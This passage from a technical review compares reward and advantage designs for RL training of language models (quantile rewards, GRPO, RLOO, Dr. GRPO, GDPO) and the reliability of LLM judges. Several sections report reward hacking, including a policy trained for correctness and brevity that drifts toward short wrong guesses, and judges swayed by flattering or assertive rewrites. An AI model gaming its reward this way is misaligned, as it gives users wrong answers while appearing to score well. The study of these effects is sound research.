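where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's answers. Z is very hard to estimate because a few rare, high rewards dominate the average. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles avoid the problem. If the scores are continuous, the quantiles of the reference policy's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Z is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. The policy can then learn its target probabilities one answer at a time. At the start of training with β = 0.1, an answer becomes more likely only if its quantile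 is above about 0.77.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the method scored 50.6% and 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, after training on two datasets. The best of three rival methods, which learned from preferences or differences in reward, scored 49.2% and 47.0%. With a Mistral policy, the method was roughly level with its closest rivals. These results show that a quantile is a workable reward, but Matrenok and colleagues did not compare the method with GRPO, so they don't show whether a quantile is better than a group-relative reward.

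They also found that the value of extra reference answers depends on where the training answers come from. More references steadily improved results when the reference policy had written the training answers, but one to three were nearly enough when a stronger model had written them. Most of the stronger model's answers lay in the sparse upper tail of the reference distribution, where extra references did little to distinguish them. The same problem will arise when a policy improves well beyond its fixed reference answers.

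### When every sample beats every anchor

Once all eight samples beat all eight anchors, every reward is 0.8. The mean is also 0.8, so every advantage is zero and the comparisons no longer change the policy. The update is already unreliable just before that point, as these three groups show (leaving out the format reward):

| Anchors beaten | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Seven samples beat 8, one beats none | 0.8 (seven times), 0 | +0.38 (seven times), −2.65 |
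| Seven samples beat 8, one beats 7 | 0.8 (seven times), 0.7 | +0.38 (seven times), −2.65 |
| All eight samples beat 8 | 0.8 (eight times) | 0 (eight times) |

As with the judge's confidence, dividing by the standard deviation hides the size of the gap, so one mistaken verdict can lower a sample's normalized reward as much as eight defeats would. Self-competitive ranking of eight samples cannot saturate in this way. Its 28 comparisons produce 28 wins, which cannot be split evenly among eight samples, so at least two samples must have different rewards.

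Saturation sets in sooner the more the policy improves. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with the larger judge and one vote, anchor-guided ranking raised the Llama policy's AlpacaEval2 score from 27.4% to 39.4%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gain means the trained policy beats its starting point about 63% of the time. If the anchors were as good as the starting policy's answers, an average sample would beat about five of the eight, which is far from saturation.

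A larger improvement could saturate the anchors. The self-competitive policy in the *RankBuffer* experiments went from 31.1% to 82.9%, which implies a 91% win rate against its starting point. At that rate, about half of all samples would beat all eight anchors, assuming independent verdicts. Some prompts would saturate well before others.

The same process occurs in training on mathematics. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), a policy's accuracy on a competition test rose from 22.1% to 32.7% over 80 steps. By then, another 443 training prompts had become too easy to produce any difference in reward. Those rewards marked answers right or wrong, but a group whose answers all beat every anchor also contributes nothing to the update, just like a group whose answers are all right.

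### Replacing the anchors during training

One remedy is to replace the anchors as the policy improves. Jia and colleagues considered using a good answer from an earlier round as the next reference, but rejected the idea because such a reference quickly became too weak. They give no measurements of this.

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, tested changing opponents more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy against stored answers from three other models. One version of the training kept the same opponent throughout. Another tracked the policy's strength with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and favoured opponents with similar ratings. These are the scores after 500 steps:

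| Opponent | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pointwise scores) | 49.01 | 37.41 | 7.79 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.20 | 35.84 | 7.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.18 | 35.55 | 7.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.46 | 34.26 | 7.86 |
| Chosen by rating | 51.18 | 38.03 | 7.82 |

Changing opponents matched the best of the three fixed opponents on AlpacaEval 2 and beat all three after the correction for length. But with that correction it led pointwise scores by only 0.6 points, and it did worse than every fixed opponent on MT-Bench. Zhao and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench result to a weakening of the main opponent, Qwen3-8B, but that opponent could not have weakened because its answers were stored in advance. The decline they cite, from 8.15 to 7.86, is in the score of the policy trained against it.

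They also trained the policy against a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. The policy's AlpacaEval 2 score peaked at 39.75 after 300 steps and fell to 37.64 by step 500, well below the scores reached with stronger opponents. Correcting for length removes most of that gap, giving 35.72 at step 500, so the gap may not be a sign of saturation. The training also gave no reward to answers more than 300 words longer than the opponent's. If the weak model wrote short answers, training against it may have limited the length of the policy's answers more than their quality.

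Two other papers favour updating the reference, but their reference is a model used to limit how far the policy moves from it. In three of four noisy settings in *ADPO* (2025), updating that model every five epochs worked better than freezing it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a small worked example in which resetting the reference lets a policy keep improving. Neither paper tests replacing the answers used as opponents.

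Matrenok and colleagues likewise suggest updating the reference policy when quantiles stop being informative. Each update changes the objective, so frequent updates would sacrifice the stability that anchors are meant to provide. Occasional updates would add relatively little compute, since generating the anchors took Wang and colleagues about an hour on 16 GPUs, compared with roughly nine hours for training.

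## Scoring each answer alone and normalising the scores

Scoring each answer alone takes eight calls to the judge for a group of eight samples, while comparing every pair takes 28. It also needs no fixed reference answers, which stop being useful once the policy surpasses them. The scores record how much the answers differ in quality, which a ranking discards.

A pointwise score depends on the judge's standards, which may be more lenient for some prompts than for others. Subtracting a group baseline reduces this problem by making the scores relative. Researchers disagree about what to subtract from the scores and what, if anything, to divide them by.

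### Comparing each score with the rest of the group

The simplest method subtracts the average reward of the other answers. For a group of m answers, the leave-one-out advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(m − 1)) · Σ rⱼ

where the sum runs over every answer except the i-th. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied this method to language models under the name RLOO, for REINFORCE leave-one-out. Kool, van Hoof and Welling had proposed it in 2019.

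RLOO fixes a weakness of the baseline that needs the least computation, a running average of all rewards since training began. Suppose that average is 6, and a prompt is so easy that its four answers score 9, 9, 8 and 8. With the running average, all four get positive advantages, including the two weaker ones. With RLOO, the advantages are +0.67 for each 9 and −0.67 for each 8. Because RLOO's baseline leaves out the answer's own reward, it also meets Williams's condition exactly.

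Ahmadian and colleagues also wanted to avoid PPO, which can require four models in memory at once. They trained Llama and Pythia policies on summarisation and on helpful, harmless dialogue. Even a basic form of REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO beat PPO with every model and dataset. They argue that a pretrained model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates are less noisy than those of the randomly initialised networks PPO was developed for. When they increased PPO's bias to reduce noise, the reward fell.

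The leave-one-out advantage can also be written as an average of gaps:

Aᵢ = (1/(m − 1)) · Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ)

A win rate is an average over the same opponents, but it counts each win as 1 and each loss as 0, whereas this formula uses the size of the gap in scores.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. This helps when a judge scores stories from 2 to 9, say, but replies to patients only from 6 to 8. Without the division, the stories would dominate training merely because the judge spreads their scores more widely.

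The trouble comes when the scores are close together because the answers are about equally good:

| Scores | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | −0.015, −0.005, +0.005, +0.015 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −0.3, −0.1, +0.1, +0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |

The scores in the second group are 20 times as far apart, but the advantages are identical. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained image generators, for which similar images of the same subject often get nearly the same score, and they blame the effect for reward hacking. A slight bias in the judge, such as scoring darker images higher, can decide the order of a closely scored group and then change the policy as much as a real difference in quality would.

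The division also amplifies random noise in the scores and small fluctuations in a judge's confidence, and it is impossible to tell from the advantages which group to trust.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the update for a nearly tied group as large as the update for any other group, when it should be much smaller. The update doesn't explode, because the rewards' distances from the mean shrink along with the standard deviation. The squares of a group's advantages average 1 unless all the rewards are equal, and no advantage in a group of m answers can exceed √(m − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they derive a gradient proportional to 1 divided by the standard deviation, as do Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) when they write in *REINFORCE++* that the advantage explodes as the standard deviation approaches zero.

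This also limits how much win rates can help with illusory advantages, since any strict ranking of four answers gives the same set of advantages, however similar the answers are. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that win rates help because they spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, but the division removes that extra spread. Win rates can make the update more accurate only if the judge orders similar answers more reliably by comparing them than by scoring each one alone. Wang, Li and colleagues believe it does, and point out that shrinking or clipping an advantage makes a mistaken update smaller without correcting its direction.

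Dividing by the group's standard deviation introduces a bias, because an unusually high reward raises the standard deviation of its own group and so reduces the advantage its answer receives. Hu and colleagues prove that this bias occurs in any finite group, although it shrinks as the group grows.

### Leaving out the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed dropping the division. Their method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), uses

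Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₘ)

which differs from the leave-one-out advantage only by a constant factor, so a change in the learning rate would make the update equal to RLOO's.

"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" argues that GRPO has a question-level difficulty bias on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. If the policy gets a problem right almost every time or wrong almost every time, the standard deviation of the rewards is small, and dividing by it gives the problem extra weight.

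Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculated the size of the effect. If k of m answers are right, the standard deviation is

s = √(k(m − k)) / m

In both methods, the update for the prompt points away from the wrong answers and toward the right ones. GRPO multiplies this direction by s, and Dr. GRPO multiplies it by s². In a group of eight, s is 0.5 when four answers are right and 0.33 when only one is. If the direction has the same length in both cases, the group with one right answer gets an update 66% as large as the other group's under GRPO and 44% as large under Dr. GRPO.

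Whether that counts as a bias depends on the goal. Without the division, training raises the policy's average accuracy. With the division and large groups, it raises the average of 2 · arcsin(√p), where p is the policy's success rate on a problem. On this scale, going from 5% to 10% counts almost twice as much as going from 50% to 55%, which some developers would want. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts and found that the policy improved on the hardest ones with GRPO but stalled on them with Dr. GRPO. For a real collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, they calculate that very easy and very hard problems provide 13.9% of the training signal without the division and 24.7% with it.

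Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier with a judge's scores than with right-or-wrong rewards. With right-or-wrong rewards and eight answers, the standard deviation is either zero, in which case there is no update, or between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division can favour one group over another by a factor of at most 1.5. A judge's scores can be arbitrarily close together, and in the example with scores from 0.80 to 0.83 the factor is 20. Evidence from mathematics problems that the division is harmless, or even useful, may therefore not carry over to stories and conversations.

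Dr. GRPO also removes the division by answer length. The original GRPO averages each answer's update over its tokens, so each token of a wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty if the answer has 1,000 tokens instead of 100. Training then favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are right. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, even though the PPO formula doesn't include it.

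They compared the two methods by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Answers grew longer under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward's growth had slowed, while Dr. GRPO kept wrong answers much shorter without losing accuracy. The effect on length probably comes from removing the division by length. Because the experiment removed both divisions together, it provides little evidence about whether dropping the division by the standard deviation helps.

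### Dividing by the spread of the whole batch

Hu and colleagues kept a division but changed the divisor. Their method, REINFORCE++, has a version for groups of answers. It first subtracts the group's mean from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of these differences over the whole training batch:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (standard deviation of all such differences in the batch)

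A batch might contain 1,024 answers to 256 prompts, so one unusual answer hardly affects the divisor. If the two groups in the earlier table made up the whole batch, the advantages would range from −0.09 to +0.09 in the first group and from −1.9 to +1.9 in the second. The second group would again have 20 times as much influence, and the overall size of the updates would still not depend on whether the judge scores out of 1 or 100.

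A simpler version samples only one answer per prompt. It has no group to compare with, so it subtracts the batch mean instead. Hu and colleagues tested this version against the group methods, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy and a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 human preferences.

| Method | Answers per prompt | Score on a chat benchmark | Average length (tokens) |
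|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation, scored 2.2 points higher than RLOO, which does not, so these results don't favour removing that division. But Hu and colleagues don't report the variation between runs, and the policy trained with GRPO moved away from its starting point much faster. They see that as a sign of reward hacking, although the benchmark score shows no harm.

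Batch-wide normalisation has a clearer advantage in their mathematics tests. In one, they trained on only 30 competition problems from 2024 and tested on the 2025 competition, an extreme setup designed to provoke overfitting. GRPO scored 95.0% on the training problems and 0.0% on the new ones, while REINFORCE++ scored 71.0% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per problem, REINFORCE++ scored 40.0% on the new problems and GRPO scored 0.4%. In a more ordinary test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to solve problems using Python. The group version of REINFORCE++ averaged 24.10% over five competitions, GRPO 22.58% and PPO 21.85%. Hu and colleagues also cite a much larger study, using 16,000 GPU-hours, in which batch-wide normalisation was only slightly better than normalisation within each group.

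REINFORCE++ also makes the broader objection that group methods teach a policy to beat its other answers to the same prompt instead of teaching it to give good answers. This objection applies to self-competitive ranking, but also to the group version of REINFORCE++, which first subtracts the group mean. An answer's reward can reflect its own quality only if the baseline comes from outside the group.

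### Normalising several rewards separately

Training often combines two or more rewards, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. The usual practice is to add them up and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can erase differences between groups. Suppose each group has two answers, and there are two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. In one group, the better answer earns one reward and the other earns none, so the totals are 1 and 0. In another group, the better answer earns both rewards and the other earns none, so the totals are 2 and 0. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages.

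GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding. For K rewards,

Aᵢ = Σₖ (rᵢₖ − meanₖ) / stdₖ

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group's values of reward k. It then normalises these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the example, earning both rewards now leads to twice the advantage of earning one.

Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Over five runs per method, GDPO typically reached higher values of both rewards than GRPO. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This version matched GDPO's gains in correctness but never learned the format properly. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness probably outweighed format. This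 experiment tests the division more directly than the Dr. GRPO paper does, and removing the division brought no overall improvement, at least when rewards with very different ranges are added together.

Treating rewards equally can be a problem if one is much easier to earn than the other. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified model of training that GRPO drifts toward the easier reward under any rule that treats the rewards symmetrically, even if the policy starts out favouring the harder one. Normalising each reward separately did not prevent this in their experiments. When asked for the remainder of a large power, one policy trained for correctness and brevity gave a wrong guess of eight tokens without showing any working.

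They address this by counting the easier reward only when the answer is also correct. Under this rule, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 58.1% of problems within four attempts, compared with 22.0% when the two rewards were simply added. Liu, Dong and colleagues had already recommended a similar condition when one goal is much harder than the other.

### Why a scaling constant might matter

Mixed rewards may also help explain the decline that Wang and colleagues saw when they multiplied win counts by a constant α above 1. If α multiplied the whole reward, GRPO's normalisation would cancel it, including its effect on noise in the win counts. Amplified noise therefore cannot explain the decline by itself, but the separate format reward might. Suppose eight answers win 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, and all but the best earn an extra reward of 1 for following the required format.

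| Reward | Advantage of the best answer |
|---|---|
| Wins only, any α | +1.53 |
| Wins and format, α = 0.1 | −1.93 |
| Wins and format, α = 10 | +1.50 |

The format determines the sign of the update at α = 0.1 but has little effect on it at α = 10. GDPO's separate normalisation would remove this dependence on α, because the winning answer would get +1.53 for its wins and −2.65 for its format at any α.

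The claim that the format reward caused the decline is inferred from the formulas, and Wang and colleagues did not test it. It holds only if the policy in that experiment wrote out its reasoning before answering, because only such policies earned a format reward. A simple check would be to repeat the experiment without the format reward. If the inference is right, performance should then be the same for every α, apart from random variation.

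### How scores relate to win rates

With groups of two, GRPO reduces the scores to a ranking. Each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the two rewards, and the standard deviation is also half that gap, so the higher-scoring answer gets +1 and the other gets −1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that, leaving aside clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the quantity GRPO maximises with groups of two depends only on how often one answer outscores another. Apart from constants, it is the same quantity as in Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains a policy to win pairwise comparisons. A pointwise judge and a pairwise judge would then produce identical updates as long as they agree on which answer is better.

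With three or more answers, the normalised scores depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between the raw scores. Vojnovic and Yun show that, in the limit of very large groups, GRPO maximises the average reward divided by the standard deviation of the previous policy's rewards. Without that division, the reward part of the objective is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

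For larger groups, the link between scores and win rates comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the judge's comparisons follow this model, so that answer i beats answer j with probability σ(rᵢ − rⱼ). For a small gap z, the curve σ(z) is close to a straight line with a slope of ¼:

σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4

Averaging over the other answers in the group gives the expected win rate of answer i:

Wᵢ ≈ ½ + ¼ · (1/(m − 1)) · Σ (rᵢ − rⱼ) = ½ + Aᵢ/4

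where Aᵢ is the leave-one-out advantage. An answer's expected win rate is therefore about one half plus a quarter of its leave-one-out advantage. For example, take four answers with scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.8. The other three scores average −0.2, so the first answer's leave-one-out advantage is 0.8 and its approximate win rate is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70. Its exact win rate is the average of σ(0.4), σ(0.6) and σ(1.4), which is 0.68.

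| Score | Leave-one-out advantage | Approximate win rate | Exact win rate | GRPO advantage from scores | GRPO advantage from exact win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +0.80 | 0.70 | 0.68 | +1.18 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | +0.27 | 0.57 | 0.56 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.01 |
| −0.8 | −1.07 | 0.23 | 0.26 | −1.57 | −1.56 |

The last two columns are nearly identical. GRPO removes the ½ by subtracting the mean and the ¼ by dividing by the standard deviation, so it makes almost no difference whether the rewards are scores or expected win rates. The approximation fails when the gaps between scores are large. If all four scores were five times as far apart, the formula would give the first answer an impossible win rate of 1.5, while the exact figure would be 0.94.

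An expected win rate is an average over many repeated comparisons, but self-competitive ranking often uses a single verdict per pair. In this example, the worst answer would beat the best one 20% of the time. The best answer's measured win rate would average 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.26 if the verdicts are independent. Adding up eight votes per pair would reduce the standard deviation to 0.09 but require 48 judge calls. Four pointwise scores would contain the same information without that noise if they were the true Bradley-Terry scores.

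The weak point of the case for pointwise scoring is its assumption that a judge's scores and comparisons reflect the same underlying preferences. If they did, ranking a group of similar answers would mostly add computation and noise. But in experiments by Wang and colleagues, one-vote ranking clearly beat the scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model. Part of that lead may come from better judgements, since the ranking judge had also learned from written reasons and reasoned before each verdict.

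## Do judges compare answers more reliably than they score them?

Ranking methods assume that a judge is more accurate when it compares two answers than when it scores each one alone. Wang and colleagues found this with their generative reward models, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes it as the usual finding: comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgement. A fair test has to give the same judge the same answers in both formats and check the results against ground truth.

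### One judge, three formats

Yu ran such a test in *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) and registered the analysis in advance. The test used a simple simulation in which a policy steers a lunar lander onto a pad. From 279 moments at different stages of training, Yu produced 2,046 short descriptions of what happened next, listing physical measurements, engine use and the outcome. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked all the descriptions from the same moment, and compared some of them in pairs. The correct choice in each pair was the description with the higher total reward in the simulation. A tie earned half a point, so guessing would give 50%.

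| Judge | Accuracy from scores | Accuracy from ranking | Accuracy from direct comparison | Pairs with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

The direct comparisons cover only 823 of the 6,792 pairs, while the other formats cover all of them. Ranking beat scoring by 7.2 points for Flash-Lite (95% interval 5.5 to 9.0) and by 10.5 points for Flash (8.5 to 12.5). Yu had predicted a smaller gap for Flash, the stronger judge. The gap was larger because Flash gave many descriptions the same score, with 731 getting a 9 and 274 getting a 0.

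Ties explain much of the difference. If each of the 47% of pairs with equal scores counted as half correct, Flash-Lite's scores ordered about 63% of the other pairs correctly, close to its 64.3% from ranking. Pairs with different scores were probably easier on average, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the main problem seems to be that the scores were too coarse. A finer scale or the probability-weighted average of grades that Lee and colleagues used might break many of the ties, but Yu tested neither.

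The accuracies look low partly because the simulation's reward includes a rule that the judges' instructions left out. Both judges' rankings were essentially perfect when one lander crashed and the other didn't, but they agreed with the reward only 62% to 66% of the time when one lander came to rest and the other ran out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the lander was already standing still on both legs and missed the landing bonus only because its engines were still firing slightly. Yu concludes that the reward understates the judges' accuracy. The reward may also exaggerate the advantage of comparing over scoring, since a judge that reasonably gives both landers a 9 gets only half a point.

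Comparison was 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring when the outcomes clearly differed, but every format was close to chance when they were nearly equal.

### What a comparison cancels and what it magnifies

A judge's score for an answer can be modeled as the sum of the answer's quality, the judge's general leniency on that prompt, and an error specific to that call. Comparing two answers in one call can cancel part of the call-specific error, because the judge is more likely to interpret the prompt the same way for both. In separate calls, it might factor brevity into one answer's score but not the other's. Comparing answers also cancels the leniency, but that is no reason to prefer comparisons, since subtracting the group's mean score does the same.

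A comparison can also magnify differences that shouldn't matter. Suppose two answers both deserve an 8, but the judge has a slight bias that adds 0.2 points for a confident tone. Both scores round to 8, but the confident answer wins every direct comparison.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured this effect with four open models as judges. They took answers that followed every formatting instruction and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, on which the original and the rewrite were equally good. Scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, but comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%.

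In a second test, on MT-Bench conversations, they took the answer that a judge had rejected, rewrote it in one of the three styles without changing the facts, and asked the judge again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when comparing and 9% of the time when scoring. The judge's size made no consistent difference.

A further test by Tripathi and colleagues counts against the explanation that scores change less simply because they are too coarse to register small differences. The judges had to choose between an answer that followed all three instructions and one that broke some of them, and they could generally identify the better answer in both formats. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed.

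That test suits scoring, though, because an answer either follows a formatting instruction or doesn't, while a story has no such threshold. The MT-Bench result is also hard to interpret, since a newer model rewrote answers by much weaker ones and may have improved some of them. The judges were released in 2024, and more recent ones may be less susceptible to at least one of the three styles. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models and found almost no correlation between an answer's relative length and the verdict (below 0.011 for every model). It did not test assertiveness or flattery.

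Researchers disagree about what it means when a judge gives two answers the same score but consistently prefers one. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts this as an inconsistency. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two older OpenAI models 29 pairs of deliberately similar answers and found average score gaps of only 0.19 and 0.36 on a ten-point scale. The models still picked winners, and on the median pair only about 5% of repeated verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan takes this to mean that comparisons exaggerate tiny differences. But the study had no ground truth, and Yu's results suggest that a judge can often pick the better of two answers it would score equally. The preference is useful if it reflects a real difference that the scale is too coarse to show, but harmful if it reflects tone.

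### Order bias

Order bias also weakens comparisons, and its size varies widely between judges. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins on MT-Bench was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small open model Qwen 3 8B. Newer models weren't always less biased. The gap was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 4.5 for the much older GPT-4o.

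A judge's order bias on one task is a poor predictor of its bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. On a set of news summaries, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) records 795 pairs for which the model chose the same position in both orders, and in 794 of them it chose the second. Long texts are particularly difficult. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 46.0% of the pairs in one dataset and 55.6% in another, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

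Pointwise scoring can have order effects too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines whether scores depend on the order in which the prompt lists the grades or the criteria, and rotates the lists to balance out any effect.

The order in which a judge sees two answers matters most when they are close in quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked six models to compare school texts that teachers had rated for readability. When the order was reversed, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict 96% of the time on the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in the teachers' ratings, and 66% of the time on the quarter with the smallest.

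### How often verdicts form cycles

Cycles are another sign of unreliable comparisons, and the win counts are enough to detect them. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula from classical statistics. For m answers, where answer i has wᵢ wins,

number of cycles = m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 − Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1)/2

The first term counts all trios. In a trio without a cycle, exactly one answer beats the other two, and an answer with w wins beats both others in w(w − 1)/2 trios. Four answers with 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins therefore have 4 − 3 = 1 cycle.

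Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the criterion was coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of trios formed cycles, compared with the 25% expected from random verdicts, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For fluency, the share of documents reached two thirds with one judge. These shares are much higher than those Liu, Zhang and colleagues found for sets of four answers, as expected with larger sets. Repairing the cycles brought one judge's coherence ranking closer to the human ranking, moved another's further away, and made no difference for the other two.

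Most cycles seem to come from close comparisons. Brocai and Becker counted a pair as tied unless the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, and strict cycles then disappeared for all six judges. The remaining inconsistencies were mostly trios in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. A judge that can't detect small differences will produce these, because two undetectable gaps can add up to a detectable one.

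A judge can avoid cycles and still be bad. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues point out that consistency measures can't detect a perfectly consistent bias.

### What the remedies can remove

Asking a judge for a verdict in both orders cancels a preference for one position, but it doubles the number of calls and produces many more ties. In *WARP* (2026), 46% of Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts became ties this way. The model's order bias on MT-Bench was less than one percentage point, so many of those ties may be close calls that it decided differently by chance. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), asking in both orders lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points on a set of adversarial pairs, because ties replaced correct verdicts. Ties do less harm in training, where each answer can get half a win.

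Choosing the order at random takes less compute. Suppose a judge picks the better answer on 70% of pairs and picks whichever comes first on the rest. With a random order, the better answer still wins 85% of the time. Yu proves that random ordering stops this kind of bias from changing the direction of the expected update, although it adds noise. Yu also trained lunar landers on comparisons with about 25% of the verdicts reversed. The average final return was 262 without errors, 250 when the errors came from order bias, and 258 when they were concentrated among near-ties. It fell to 70 when errors were equally likely on all pairs. These runs used far more comparisons than a group of eight answers can provide.

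Repeated votes reduce random error. Yagubyan's judges reversed 13.6% of their verdicts on average, and it took 11 votes for the majority to match the result of 50 votes 95% of the time. But voting only makes the judge's most common verdict more likely to win, even if that verdict is wrong. If a judge picks the better answer 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent votes will be right 75% of the time. If a bias towards confident prose or the judge's own text lowers that 60% to 40%, the majority will be right only 25% of the time.

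Repeated voting doesn't remove order bias either, unless the order changes between votes. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again but had order biases of more than 12 percentage points.

Rubrics address a different source of error. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that on subjective tasks the verdict often depends on which criteria the judge chooses. In one of their examples, a judge comparing stories was about to focus on originality, although the human annotator had cared about verifiable facts. A rubric sets the criteria in advance, so they can't change from one call to the next, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will apply them. In Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test, the judges were given a single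 criterion and told to ignore length, and they still favoured wordier answers.

### Different formats in training

When Aggarwal and colleagues trained a small model on its own judgements, comparing all pairs of answers worked better than scoring each answer on its own. The judge gave each answer in a pair a score instead of picking a winner, so the advantage can't come from converting scores into wins and losses.

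The advantage of all-pairs comparison could come from the number of judgements. With eight samples, each answer's reward was the average of 14 scores under all-pairs comparison but a single score under pointwise scoring. Averaging 14 pointwise scores per answer would have been a fairer control. The pivot method, which needs only about twice as many calls as pointwise scoring, had a much smaller advantage over it. Without the correction for length, the pivot method scored 42.8 on AlpacaEval 2, below pointwise scoring's 46.2.

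Aggarwal and colleagues also had the judge score answers in groups of three. This raised the result on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 8.5 to 10.1, but lowered the result on its creative writing prompts from 14.7 to 13.1 and on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 from 43.9 to 42.0. The margins of error overlap on both Arena-Hard measures, so larger sets have no clear advantage over pairs.

When a judge ranks several answers together, its ranking of any two can also depend on the others. Tripathi and colleagues asked two Llama 3 models to rank three answers, then replaced one. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, although some reversals may be random.

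### When the premise holds

Self-competitive ranking compares samples from a single policy. These are often close in quality, and judges are least reliable on close pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that mistakes on close pairs do little harm. Across their judges and datasets, consistency on the most distant pairs correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking, compared with 0.25 for the closest pairs. But they ranked 200 texts of widely varying quality. A group of eight similar samples may contain no distant pairs, and dividing by the standard deviation of its rewards still gives its update the same weight as any other group's.

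Yu's attempt to train a lunar lander with an AI judge shows how much the choice of pairs matters. The lander also had to land on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge preferred the landing on the left in 98% of test pairs. Yet in the first experiment, all five policies crashed in every episode. Early in training, almost every comparison was between two crashes, and the descriptions left out the speeds that would have shown which one was closer to a landing.

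After Yu added the missing details, the policies learned to finish on the left in 97% to 100% of the episodes that didn't end in a crash. But they landed only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for policies trained on error-free comparisons. The judge was still right only 53% of the time on pairs of nearly equal crashes. Testing a judge on clear-cut pairs is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will work in training, and the test should use samples from the policy itself.

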